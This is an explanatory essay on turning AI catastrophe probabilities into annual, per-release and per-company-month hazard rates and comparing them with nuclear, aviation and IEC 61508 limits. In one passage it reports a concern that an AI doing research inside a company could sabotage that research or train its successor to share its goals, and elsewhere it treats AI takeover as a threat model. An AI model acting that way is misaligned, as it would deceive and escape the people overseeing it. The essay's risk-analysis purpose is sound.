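Gan's two papers apply the distinction between state and step hazard to the AI Futures Project's example of a 75% chance of catastrophe during an 18-month takeoff. That chance corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39, an average of about 0.077 a month.

In Gan's scenario, however, three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in roughly the last three months of the takeoff. The hazard rate averages about 0.35 a month over those three months, which is a 29% chance of catastrophe each month, and about 0.023 a month, or 2.3%, over the first 15. The average over the whole takeoff is more than three times the rate in the first 15 months and less than a quarter of the rate in the last three.

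Even these two rates smooth out a steep rise in the hazard rate, which begins at only 0.0047 a month and has reached 1.20 by the time the takeoff finishes. The rise comes from two assumptions. The first is that AI speeds up the research that leads to better AI while computing power keeps growing, so capability advances about 28 times faster at the end than at the start. The second is that each unit of capability gained becomes nine times as dangerous. Multiplied together, these increases make the final hazard rate roughly 250 times the initial one.

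The total and the timing are based on judgement rather than data. The AI Futures Project supplied the 75% and the 18 months, and Gan assumed that three quarters of the danger comes late and that half of it is state hazard. Both papers use the same scenario, so the second adds no independent support for the late peak. It is still a useful example, because people who expect AI to speed up its own development have a reason to expect the danger to be concentrated in a short period.

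An average rate can be below a limit even when the peak rate exceeds it. Gan's scenario includes a ceiling of 0.0492 a month for all companies together, which the average of 0.077 exceeds. If the total probability were 25%, a value that Gan also tests, and the danger were distributed in the same way, the average would be about 0.016 a month, a third of the ceiling. But the rate in the last three months would be about 0.072 a month, nearly one and a half times the ceiling.

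The choice of year has a similar effect. By Gan's equations, the original scenario has about a 15% chance of catastrophe in the first 12 months and about a 74% chance in the last 12 months, if no catastrophe has happened before then. The constant-hazard conversion gives 60% a year, which is well above the first figure and below the second.

### What slowing down does to the rate

If all the danger in Gan's scenario were step hazard, doubling the takeoff to 36 months would halve the average rate from 0.077 to 0.039 a month. The total probability would still be 75%, because AI would advance through the same steps. A company could report that it had halved its monthly risk without making a catastrophe any less likely.

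When half the danger is state hazard, slowing development can lower the average rate while making catastrophe more likely. If developers spend twice as long at every level of capability and learn nothing extra about safety, the step hazard still adds up to 0.69, but the state hazard doubles from 0.69 to 1.39. The average rate falls by a quarter, to 0.058 a month, while the probability of catastrophe rises from 75% to 87.5%.

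Gan's own calculations give a smaller increase for a rule that caps the share of computing power used to improve AI. The rule extends the takeoff to 30 months and, if safety research achieves nothing, adds 5.4 percentage points to the probability. Much of the extra time comes early in the takeoff, when the models are less dangerous.

Slowing down looks much better if people use the time to make AI safer. Gan's scenario assumes that a month of safety research at the usual level cuts every later hazard by 8.3%. In the simplest case, a 12-month pause at the start adds only 0.018 to the cumulative hazard, because the first model is not very dangerous, and the year of research cuts the later hazard from 1.386 to 0.493. The total of 0.511 means a 40% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%. However, Gan chose the 8.3% so that the result would match a 40% figure from the AI Futures Project, so the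 calculation is not evidence that a pause would work this well.

After month 15.9, pausing for an extra month adds more hazard than the usual amount of safety research removes, because the current model is already dangerous and little of the takeoff remains for that research to make safer.

Growing computing power complicates this because developers would resume after a pause with more of it and spend less time at the later, more dangerous levels. Gan finds that, for this reason, a 12-month pause at the start would lower the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research achieved nothing. This result assumes that step hazard is proportional to speed (ζ = 1). If ζ is higher, faster progress after the pause could add more risk than the shorter exposure removes.

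A limit on the monthly rate only weakly protects against a high total risk. Development that stayed at Gan's ceiling of 0.0492 a month for 30 months would have a 77% chance of ending in catastrophe, slightly more than the 75% at full speed. The policies that Gan simulates have a much lower chance of catastrophe because their hazard is well below the ceiling most of the time. A regulator who wants to limit the total risk could cap cumulative hazard instead.

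### Which rate to report

The right figure depends on the decision it is meant to inform. The last column gives the values for Gan's full-speed scenario.

| Decision | Figure to report | Full-speed scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to accept the risk of the whole takeoff, or of a slower one | Cumulative probability | 75% |
| How forecasts with different periods compare | Average hazard rate | 0.077 per month |
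| Whether the danger ever exceeds a limit | Highest rate, and the time over which it was measured | 0.35 per month over the last three months; 1.20 at the very end |
| Whether to continue or pause now | Current hazard rate and the cumulative hazard still to come | 0.0047 per month and 1.39 at the start |

If the average rate is below a limit, the analyst also needs the highest rate over any period of the length the limit uses. For an annual limit, this is the rate over the most dangerous 12 months. Multiplying the peak monthly rate by twelve would exaggerate the annual risk.

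Most published forecasts don't include enough dates to show when risk peaks. In those cases, an analyst can report the average rate and state an assumption about timing, for example that three quarters of the risk falls in one sixth of the period, as it roughly does in Gan's scenario. The rate during that sixth would be 4.5 times the average. If a forecast depends on AI arriving, the assumed arrival rate should appear beside the result, because the same 20% forecast can imply a risk of 3% or 15% over the next decade.

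## Rates per release, per company and per month

A year suits a nuclear site, which runs all the time. The danger from AI may come in larger lumps. Koessler and colleagues think that much of it could stem from a few decisions by AI companies, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model. A limit on each such decision would help a company decide whether to go ahead, which an annual rate for the whole industry can't do. (Worked figures without a named source are again illustrative arithmetic.)

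### Choosing the exposure unit

| Exposure unit | Decision it fits | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | Whether to start training a model | Later changes to the model, and how people use it |
| Release | Whether to let the public use a model | Use inside the company before release, and how long the model stays in use |
| Month of operation, all companies | How much risk a country accepts in total | Which company causes the risk |
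| Company-month | Whether one company may carry on as it is | How many companies there are |

The most serious risk that a count of releases leaves out is from internal use. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation, warns that an AI doing research inside a company could sabotage that research or train the next model to share its own goals, even before the public had access to it. It therefore proposes allowing companies to do AI research only with models that finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. A count of releases would also have missed the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, because it happened during a test.

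California's SB 53 begins to cover this gap. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*).

A rate per company-month covers internal use, because it counts every month whether or not the company releases anything. But something a company does in March might cause a disaster in September, after a thief has copied the model. Anyone who sets a monthly limit has to specify which month that risk counts toward. March is the better choice, because the company can still decide against the action then.

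### Limits per demand and per hour

Engineers already use both kinds of unit in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. Such a system might shut a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. Each time the system has to act is called a "demand". Lundteigen and Rausand list three modes of operation in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*: low demand (less than one demand a year), high demand (more than one a year) and continuous (the demand is always present).

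The standard limits failures per demand for the low-demand mode and failures per hour for the other two. Intertek (2026), a testing company, gives the target ranges for the standard's four safety integrity levels, of which level 4 is the strictest.

| Level | Chance of failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |
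| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |

Every figure in the middle column is 10,000 times the one to its right. The chipmaker Analog Devices points out that the two measures give the same result when there is one demand per 10,000 hours, or roughly one a year, so the standard is no more lenient towards rarely used systems.

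A simple formula connects them:

accidents per year = demands per year × chance of failure per demand

Engineers can also use it in reverse. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* explains that they start from the accident rate they can tolerate and the expected rate of demands, then work out how reliable the system has to be. Suppose the tolerable rate is 1 in 10,000 per year and the pressure gets too high once every five years. The system can then fail on at most 1 demand in 2,000, which is level 3. If the pressure got too high twice as often, the system would have to be twice as reliable.

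The formula overestimates accidents when demands are frequent. If a system breaks once every ten years and inspectors test it once a year, it is broken about 5% of the time on average. If it also has to act every day, the formula gives 5% of 365, or about 18 accidents a year. But an accident would follow within a day of the system breaking, and if somebody then repairs it, there is only about one accident every ten years. Analog Devices notes that the accident rate can't exceed the rate at which the system breaks, and this is why the standard switches to failures per hour.

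For AI, a release can take the place of a demand. The same problem then arises if many releases share one flaw.

### Sharing a total among releases

If a total probability P covers N releases and each release is equally dangerous, the chance of catastrophe per release is:

risk per release = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/N)

This is the formula for an annual probability, with releases in place of years. When P is small, dividing it by N is accurate enough.

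The formula can convert either a limit or an estimate. A limit of one in a million per year, shared among 50 releases a year, allows each release a risk of 2 in 100 million. An estimate of 10% over ten years, shared among 400 releases, comes to about 0.026% per release, or 1 in 3,800.

Dividing the second result by the first gives a ratio of about 13,200, compared with 10,500 for the annual rates earlier. The danger is the same, but the ratio is higher because the limit assumes 50 releases a year, while 400 releases in ten years is only 40 a year. Using 40 a year in both calculations raises the limit to 2.5 in 100 million per release and returns the ratio to 10,500.

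Dividing an annual risk estimate and an annual limit by the same number of releases leaves their ratio unchanged, so the conversion can't make AI look safer or more dangerous against that limit. Converting to releases is useful when the limit is stated per release, or when a company has to decide about one model.

A limit per release caps the total risk only if the number of releases is also limited. Wasil and colleagues' limit of 1 in 100,000 for AI escaping human control doesn't specify a time period. If it applies to each release, 40 releases a year would allow a total risk of about 0.4% over ten years, compared with 0.01% if it applies to each year. A developer could also split one release into several and get a new allowance for each. A single annual limit for all releases removes that incentive.

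American regulators of rocket launches have used both separate limits and a shared total, though for types of accident instead of AI releases. According to Koessler and colleagues, the regulators used to set separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They then replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The old limits added up to 90 in a million, so the total hardly changed, but an operator whose rocket posed almost no toxic risk could now accept more than twice as much risk from debris.

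### Releases are not equally dangerous

Many releases are cheaper, faster or smaller versions of existing models. These releases add little risk if the main danger is step hazard, which comes from advances in capability. Suppose that 40 of the 400 releases advance the frontier and account for 90% of the cumulative hazard. Each of the 40 then carries a risk of about 0.24%, and each of the other 360 about 0.003%. Dividing the hazard equally would assign every release 0.026%, which is about a ninth of the risk from a frontier release and nine times the risk from any other.

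A regulator could count only releases that exceed the previous best model on some measure of capability. The total risk would then be divided among 40 releases instead of 400. The regulator would need a measure that companies can't easily manipulate, and the count would still miss a smaller model that gave many more people access to an existing ability.

The releases are not independent either. In an extreme case, all 400 models have the same hidden flaw or none of them does, and the flaw would cause a catastrophe at the first release. The first release then carries the entire 10% risk, and if it causes no catastrophe, the other 399 carry none. The average is still 0.026% per release, but no single release has that risk. A company that used the average to approve the first release would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 380.

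Real models fall between this case and full independence. Developers often build many products on a few base models, so one unresolved flaw can cause failures in all of them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) lists this among the risks of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The owner of a closed model can fix every copy at once, but a fix for an open-weight model works only where other developers choose to install it.

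### Old models stay in use

A limit per release also treats the danger as if it ended soon after the release. A company can withdraw a closed model, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

Suppose that developers release 40 models a year for ten years and withdraw none, and that each model adds the same small hazard for as long as it exists. An average of 20 models are in use during the first year and 380 during the tenth. If the total risk is again 10%, the annual risk rises from about 0.1% to 2%, even though the pace of releases is constant.

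Koessler and colleagues suggest a twelve-month period for AI risk thresholds, but in the example, the first twelve months after each release contain only 19% of the ten-year hazard. A developer could meet the limit for every release while the other 81% went uncounted. Counting model-years instead of releases would solve this problem, although nobody knows how many copies of open-weight models are still running.

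The example probably exaggerates the effect for most models. An old model becomes less dangerous as defences improve, and few people will keep using it if a better one is free. Tse and colleagues also note that the largest open-weight models need so much computing power that misuse is concentrated among well-resourced groups. They leave loss of control out of their framework because they find no substantial evidence that the risk is greater with open release than with closed release. The build-up of old models is therefore mainly a reason to adjust estimates of misuse rather than of AI takeover.

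### A cap of 1% per company per month

The AI Futures Project's proposals include a limit stated per company-month. The proposals followed an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. The simplest of the project's four options is a temporary pause on improving frontier models. The next two restrict how companies divide their computing power and which models they may use for AI research. The fourth, which the project considers the best if done well, limits risk directly.

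Under the fourth option, independent assessors would work inside each company with the same access as employees. They would estimate the existential risk from the company's operations over a coming period, and the government would take a weighted average of their estimates. A company whose average exceeded the limit would have to reduce its risk. It could, for example, slow down, switch to a safer method that needed ten times as much computing power, or withdraw a model that had misbehaved.

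The project illustrates the limit with these figures, and stresses that it is highly uncertain about them:

- At full speed, the takeoff described earlier would last 1.5 years and carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover.
- Regulation could lower this to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China.
- There would be three frontier companies.

It concludes that the average risk would be roughly 1% per month. The note attached to this figure discusses when a takeover should count as having happened, but contains no calculation. The possible points range from when a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's own data centre to when more than a billion people have died.

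The calculation can be reconstructed. A 40% probability is a cumulative hazard of −ln(0.6), or 0.511. Three companies operating for 18 months make 54 company-months, so the hazard is 0.511/54, or 0.0095, per company-month. That is a 0.94% chance of takeover per company per month. Simply dividing 40% by 54 gives 0.74%, which also rounds to 1%. For the 75% risk at full speed, the hazard calculation gives about 2.5%.

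The sum is therefore right for a takeoff of 18 months. But 18 months is the length at full speed, and the 40% assumes regulation that would slow companies down. The project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, so regulation might lengthen the takeoff by up to a year. The table shows how a longer takeoff or a fourth company would change the result.

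| Companies and length | Company-months | Monthly risk per company for a 40% total | Total if every company stays at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three, 18 months | 54 | 0.94% | 42% |
| Four, 18 months | 72 | 0.71% | 52% |
| Three, 30 months | 90 | 0.57% | 60% |

With a 30-month takeoff, a monthly cap of 1% would allow a 60% chance of takeover instead of the intended 40%. To keep to 40%, the average would have to be just over 0.5%. If a regulator set a limit on the total risk instead of a fixed monthly cap, it could divide that total again whenever a company joined or the timetable changed.

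A single company at the 1% cap would have an 11.4% chance of causing a takeover within a year, and three such companies would have a combined chance of 30.4%. The project itself calls the cap "enormously high" by aviation standards.

The figure is also an average. The project expects less risk early in the takeoff than later, so it would set the maximum for any one month above 1%. If three quarters of the hazard fell in the last three of the 18 months, as in the earlier scenario, a 40% total would mean about 0.3% per company per month for the first 15 months and 4.2% for the last three. A flat 1% cap would allow more than three times the expected risk at the start and less than a quarter of it at the end. Raising the cap to 4.2% for the whole takeoff would be much worse, because companies could then take that much risk in the early months too.

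The proposal depends on assessors who can produce such numbers. METR, which evaluates frontier models, has published a risk report based on access that companies gave it voluntarily, but the AI Futures Project notes that the report contains no quantitative estimates. The project also admits that monthly assessments might neglect slower dangers, such as a competitor stealing a model or copying its abilities, and might give companies too little reason to fund long-term safety research.

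### Total and marginal risk

The calculations so far divide up a total risk. Many proposed limits for AI instead concern *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds to an existing danger. Criminals attacked computers long before AI could help them, so it would be unreasonable to hold an AI company responsible for every cyberattack.

Koessler and colleagues prefer marginal limits, stated in percentage points, for dangers that AI makes worse. If the chance of a certain attack is 2% a year and a model raises it to 2.1%, the model has added 0.1 percentage points, a relative increase of 5%. They advise against relative figures because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. A marginal limit still needs a time period, because 0.1 points in one year is a different amount of risk from 0.1 points over a model's lifetime.

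*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates each risk first without language models and then with them. Subtracting the first estimate from the second gives the marginal risk, but the paper notes that loss-of-control scenarios have no such baseline to subtract. Most p(doom) figures include these scenarios, so those figures are closer to total risks than to marginal ones.

The baseline can also be a world that already contains other AI systems, and then the result depends on which ones. Companies compare a new model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model, or competitors' models. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a moving baseline can hide a gradual rise in total risk.

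Suppose that each new model raises the annual chance of an attack by 0.05 percentage points, starting from 2%, and that the limit on the increase is 0.1 points. Every release passes if it is compared only with the previous model, even though the annual chance reaches 4.5% after 50 releases. The third release would exceed the limit if the increase were measured from the original 2%.

Counting only the risk that a model adds to competitors' models can miss risk that the models share. Suppose two companies release equally capable models, and either model alone would give the same group of terrorists a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance is still 1% with both models available, so each company can truthfully claim that its own release adds nothing. The two marginal risks add up to zero, although the total is 1%. Dividing the total equally would assign 0.5% to each company.

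A share of p(doom) therefore can't be compared with a limit on marginal risk. The 0.026% per release calculated above is one way to divide a total, and doesn't measure how much the risk would change if one company held back its model. A company needs to know that change when deciding whether to release, while a government needs the total to decide how much danger the public should face.

Koessler and colleagues also warn that if companies count the models their competitors are expected to release, each might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. European transport regulators compare new systems with existing ones too, but they require a new system to be at least as good overall as those already in service. That rule works against a gradual increase in risk, whereas a marginal limit allows each new system to be slightly more dangerous than the last.

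### The risk tolerances that developers have stated

It would be simplest to compare a risk estimate with the limit an AI company has set for itself. Stelling and colleagues looked for such limits in the safety frameworks of twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Total scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%.

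None of the twelve companies states a risk tolerance that combines a severity with a probability, and none scored above 10% on that criterion. Some state only a severity. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. For misuse, xAI gives a figure of more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but it sets no tolerance for loss of control. Google DeepMind explicitly declines to attach risk acceptance criteria to its thresholds for misaligned AI, which it describes as exploratory.

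A risk threshold needs both a severity and a probability. OpenAI's definition gives only a severity, which is consistent with a limit of one in a million per year or one in ten per release, so a converted p(doom) cannot be compared with it.

Two of the frameworks, OpenAI's and Anthropic's, also account for competitors' actions through clauses on marginal risk. Anthropic wrote that it might lower its requirements if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. The example of the two companies uses the same reasoning.

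The study covers only what companies have published, and some may use numerical limits internally. Anthropic released a new version of its policy in February 2026, after the assessment had closed, so its score and the clause quoted here may not describe the current policy. Zhipu AI (now Z.AI) was one of six companies that had promised a framework but not published one. It has since written the open-weight framework with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. That document sets "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early warnings, and notes that nobody has yet set risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models.

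Companies may have a legal reason to avoid numerical risk limits. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. A promise to keep the risk below 1 in 10,000 per release would be much easier to enforce than a promise to avoid "severe" risk, because a regulator would have a definite limit to check.

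## How much weight a converted figure can carry

Turning "10% within a decade" into "1.05% a year" gives an estimate the same unit as a regulator's limit, but it doesn't add any evidence. How far to rely on the result depends on what the original probability meant, whose estimates went into it, and how wrong they could be. (Worked figures without a named source are again illustrative arithmetic.)

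### Frequencies and degrees of belief

A probability can be a frequency, meaning how often something happens in repeated trials, or a degree of belief, meaning how confident a person is about something that may happen only once. If a type of pump fails on 3 out of 10,000 starts, its 0.03% chance of failing is a frequency, which anyone can check by testing more pumps. Evan Hubinger's estimate of at least a 10% chance of extinction within the next decade is a degree of belief, because nobody can repeat the decade to measure how often extinction happens.

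Nuclear limits are expressed as frequencies, but engineers have to estimate whether a reactor meets them, because nobody has watched one for ten million years. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the usual method of estimation to the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Engineers break an accident down into smaller events, such as a valve sticking, then estimate the probability of each and combine them. The result still depends partly on judgement, because the engineers may have missed a way for the plant to fail. But inspectors can check many of the individual probabilities against records of real equipment, whereas there are no records of AI takeovers to check an estimate against.

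A rate calculated from a degree of belief may not describe how often anything happens. The forecaster who is 90% sure that everyone is safe and 10% sure that AI will kill everyone within ten years gets an average rate of about 1% a year, but the actual rate isn't 1% in either case. The forecaster can't tell which case is real, so 1% is still the right figure to compare with a limit, but it doesn't mean that a catastrophe happens once a century.

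The essay *'Dissolving' AI Risk* emphasizes this distinction. Its survey asked 42 people how likely each of six steps was, all of which would have to happen for an out-of-control AI, once built, to cause a catastrophe. Multiplying the average answers gives 18.7%. The essay instead modelled the whole spread of answers and concluded that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%, because one low number anywhere in the chain makes the product low. That may describe the most likely world well, but it doesn't determine the overall probability. In the 90/10 example, the most likely world is safe, but the chance of catastrophe is still 10%.

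### What surviving some years should change

People who agree on a ten-year probability can disagree about what several years without a catastrophe would show. All three beliefs in the table imply about a 10% chance of catastrophe over the first decade.

| Belief | Risk in year 1 | Risk in year 6, after five safe years | Risk in year 11, after ten safe years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The danger is 1.05% every year | 1.05% | 1.05% | 1.05% |
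| 10% chance that catastrophe is certain within ten years, and equally likely in each | 1.00% | 1.05% | 0% |
| 10% chance that the danger is 30% every year; otherwise none | 3.0% | 0.55% | 0.09% |

The third row shows how the revision works. A world with a 30% chance of catastrophe each year has only a 17% chance of lasting five years, while a safe world is certain to last. After five safe years, the chance of being in the dangerous world has therefore fallen from 10% to 1.8%. The chance of catastrophe in the next year is 30% of that, or about 0.55%.

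In the second row, the chance of being in the dangerous world also falls, from 10% to 5.3%. But the catastrophe would now have to happen within the remaining five years, so the yearly risk rises slightly before dropping to zero.

Surviving a period is evidence about a danger only if the danger was present. If nobody has built superhuman AI by 2031, reaching 2031 safely is very weak evidence about whether people could control it. A forecaster who expected it sooner should move the probability of catastrophe to later years rather than conclude that the danger has passed.

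### Combining estimates before or after conversion

Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe in the next ten years at 1% and another puts it at 50%. The mean of the two probabilities is 25.5%, which converts to a hazard rate of 2.9% a year. Converting each probability first gives rates of 0.1% and 6.9% a year, and their mean is 3.5%.

Both results are correct, but they apply to different times. If each forecaster is equally likely to be right, the hazard rate starts at 3.5% a year. Each year without a catastrophe makes the pessimist less likely to be right, so the rate falls, reaching 2.4% by the end of the decade. The average over the whole decade is 2.9%. An analyst who wants one rate for the period should therefore average the probabilities and then convert the result. If the forecasters used different periods, the analyst first has to restate their estimates for the same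 one.

The order of averaging and converting hardly matters when every estimate is low. For estimates of 1% and 10% over ten years, averaging first gives 0.57% a year and converting first gives 0.58%. The order matters a lot when one estimate is close to 100%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists a p(doom) of 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. If nine people said 1% over ten years and a tenth person said 99.9%, averaging first would give 1.2% a year and converting first would give 7%. An answer of 100% converts to an infinite rate. AI Impacts' survey of December 2024 included such answers, according to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, so its respondents' separate rates have no finite mean.

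The median avoids this problem because conversion keeps the answers in the same order, so the middle respondent stays the same. The choice between the median and the mean still affects the result. The table uses the December 2024 survey, with Hanania's quartiles and Portfolio's mean for the basic question. That question had no time limit, so the table shows results for a short and a long period.

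| Answer | Probability | Hazard rate if over 10 years | Hazard rate if over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 1% | 0.10% per year | 0.010% per year |
| Median | 10% | 1.05% per year | 0.105% per year |
| Mean | 18.3% | 2.0% per year | 0.20% per year |
| Upper quartile | 25% | 2.9% per year | 0.29% per year |

Using the mean instead of the median roughly doubles the rate, though it tripled the rate for the 2023 survey's 100-year question. The mean suits someone who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right, while the median describes what a typical respondent believes. In this survey, the missing time period matters more than the choice between mean and median.

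### How far forecasters disagree

Everyone in the 2022 forecasting tournament answered the same questions with the same deadlines, so the spread in their answers mostly reflects real disagreement. The table converts their forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100 into annual rates, taking the period as 78 years. It compares these rates with ONR's level (1 in 10,000 per year) and objective (1 in a million per year) for one person's risk of death.

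| Forecast | Probability by 2100 | Rate per year | Multiple of ONR's level | Multiple of ONR's objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, upper quartile | 12% | 0.16% | 16 | 1,600 |
| AI experts, median | 3% | 0.039% | 3.9 | 390 |
| AI experts, lower quartile | 0.25% | 0.0032% | 0.3 | 32 |
| Superforecasters, upper quartile | 1% | 0.013% | 1.3 | 130 |
| Superforecasters, median | 0.38% | 0.0049% | 0.5 | 49 |

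ONR's level falls within both the middle half of the experts' answers and the 95% confidence interval for their median. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report that interval as 0.49% to 10%, which converts to 0.6 to 14 times ONR's level.

The experts disagreed even more about the near future. Their individual answers for extinction by 2030 spanned about ten orders of magnitude, with a median of 0.02%, compared with 0.0001% for the superforecasters. Some of this spread is probably because tiny probabilities are hard to think about. When the organisers asked members of the public about extinction from any cause by 2100, the median was 5% when people answered in percentages, but about 1 in 30 million when people answered in odds and saw examples of rare events.

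The tournament forecasters' accuracy so far gives little basis for choosing whose estimates of long-run risk to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examined the 38 tournament questions that had known answers and found no significant correlation between people's accuracy on them and their views on long-run risk. Experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate.

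Superforecasters predicted progress on four AI benchmarks less accurately than the experts did, giving an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred, compared with the experts' 24.6%. Their low estimates of catastrophe risk depended partly on expecting slow progress, so this result is evidence against those estimates. The evidence is weak, because four benchmarks are a small sample and faster progress doesn't necessarily mean greater danger.

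### The case against using these probabilities in policy

In the essay that AI as Normal Technology reposted in 2026, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that a unique event can have a probability. They object that nobody can justify a particular number for AI extinction to a sceptic, and that governments shouldn't impose costly restrictions based on numbers they can't justify. They consider three ways a forecaster might try to justify one.

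One way to estimate a probability is to count past cases, as a car insurer does. Human extinction caused by AI has no similar past cases, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that the usual substitutes, such as animal extinctions or the industrial revolution, provide no evidence about whether people will lose control of superintelligent AI.

Another method is to calculate from a theory. This works for asteroids, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook aims to do something similar for AI. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, suggests that its forecasts of smaller losses, which people can check, might be informative about larger ones. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, doubts that counting AI deaths would help, because there are too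 few for a reliable trend and any trend would describe current AI rather than the future systems that people worry about.

That leaves personal judgement, which a forecaster could support with a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor show why such a record fails to support forecasts of rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of everything. One always reports it, while the other does the same but never reports less than 1%. Showing reliably that the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts with one standard scoring method and about a trillion with another.

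This is a serious problem for converted rates because 1% over a century is almost exactly ONR's level. A forecaster who never goes below 1% would always put AI at or above that level, and nobody could detect the habit from any realistic track record.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, since people who fear AI are more likely to study or forecast it. They set aside the reasons forecasters might underestimate the danger, partly because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict people's freedom. In their more conciliatory 2026 preface, they support quantitative forecasting in general, and Narayanan mentions that he advises a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute.

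Their argument against treating 3% as a measurement is convincing, but it doesn't show that the true risk is low. They also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay, asks how they can be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk.

### Why nuclear and aviation comparisons can mislead

The limit that a converted figure is compared with also presents a difficulty. At the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris, the UK's AI Security Institute and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, brought together AI companies, regulators, and people from the nuclear and aviation industries. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI: Insights from the AI Action Summit*, a blog post on the OECD's AI site, summarises the participants' views but does not give an official OECD position.

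Participants gave two reasons why numerical limits like those for aircraft would be hard to set for frontier AI. The systems are new and keep changing, so there is little data on past incidents. They are also general-purpose, so nobody can list everything they might do. Jackson and colleagues make a related point about nuclear risk assessment, one of the methods behind such limits. It assumes that engineers can identify most kinds of failure in advance, which is a poor assumption for AI systems that work in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error.

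Some participants at the summit replied that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing limits for it. This is a fair reply to the claim that AI is too new for limits, but not to the point about general-purpose systems, because a nuclear power reactor has a single purpose.

The difference in methods affects the estimate more than the limit. Society can decide that nobody should face a 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death from AI, even if it doesn't know how to measure that risk. But a nuclear operator's estimate of 0.005% a year is better evidence of safety than the same estimate from a forecaster, because the operator had to support its figure with a detailed analysis of the plant.

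### Replies, tested on high and low estimates

One reply to these doubts is that the estimated risk from AI exceeds the limits by so much that large errors don't matter. Hubinger's minimum converts to about 105 times ONR's level, so the risk would still be above that level even if he had exaggerated it a hundredfold. A reader quoted under Hanania's article argues similarly that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for much the same policy response.

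The same reasoning applies to low estimates. The superforecasters' median of 0.0001% by 2030 is about 1 in 8 million per year. It could be eight times too low and still meet the objective, or 800 times too low and still meet the level. A large margin therefore shows that even a large error in one estimate wouldn't change the verdict, but it doesn't show which estimate to start from.

Between these extremes, errors matter a lot. Narayanan and Kapoor ask what difference it makes whether policymakers believe the risk is 1% or 0.01%. Spread over a century, a 1% risk corresponds to ONR's level and a 0.01% risk to its objective.

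A better version of the reply asks how much weight a reader has to give the high estimate before AI exceeds the limit:

weight needed = total risk the limit allows over the period ÷ estimated probability

ONR's level allows a total risk of 0.1% over a decade, which is 1% of Hubinger's 10%. So someone who gives Hubinger's figure a 1% chance of being right, and otherwise sees no danger, puts the risk from AI at ONR's level. A chance of 1 in 10,000 is enough to reach the objective.

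This version can be used even when estimates differ by many orders of magnitude, but it can be abused. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine announcing an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years. If the aliens would kill everyone, a weight of only 1 in 80,000 on that claim would put the risk above ONR's objective. A weight of 1% on Hubinger's estimate is easier to defend, since he works on AI safety and many other researchers share his concern, but a reader still needs a reason for it.

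Another reply is that refusing to estimate also implies a judgement. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, points out that Narayanan and Kapoor call the risk "negligible" in one possible case, and that readers will interpret such words as very different numbers. If "negligible" means below ONR's objective, it means less than a 0.001% chance per decade, a claim that needs evidence as much as Hubinger's 10% does. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists the AI researcher Yann LeCun's estimate as under 0.01%, but doesn't say over what period. The upper limit of that estimate would almost exactly match the objective if the period is a century, but would be ten times too high if it is ten years.

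Low estimates can at least be checked for consistency. The Metaculus employee imagines a sceptic who puts existential risk at 1 in 1,000,000 but would raise it to 1 in 1,000 if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1% chance. Multiplying 1% by 1 in 1,000 gives 1 in 100,000, so the sceptic's beliefs imply at least ten times the stated risk. The other person in the example starts at 10%, gives the attack an 80% chance, and would move to 10.2% if it happened. Those figures are consistent if the person would drop to 9.2% without an attack.

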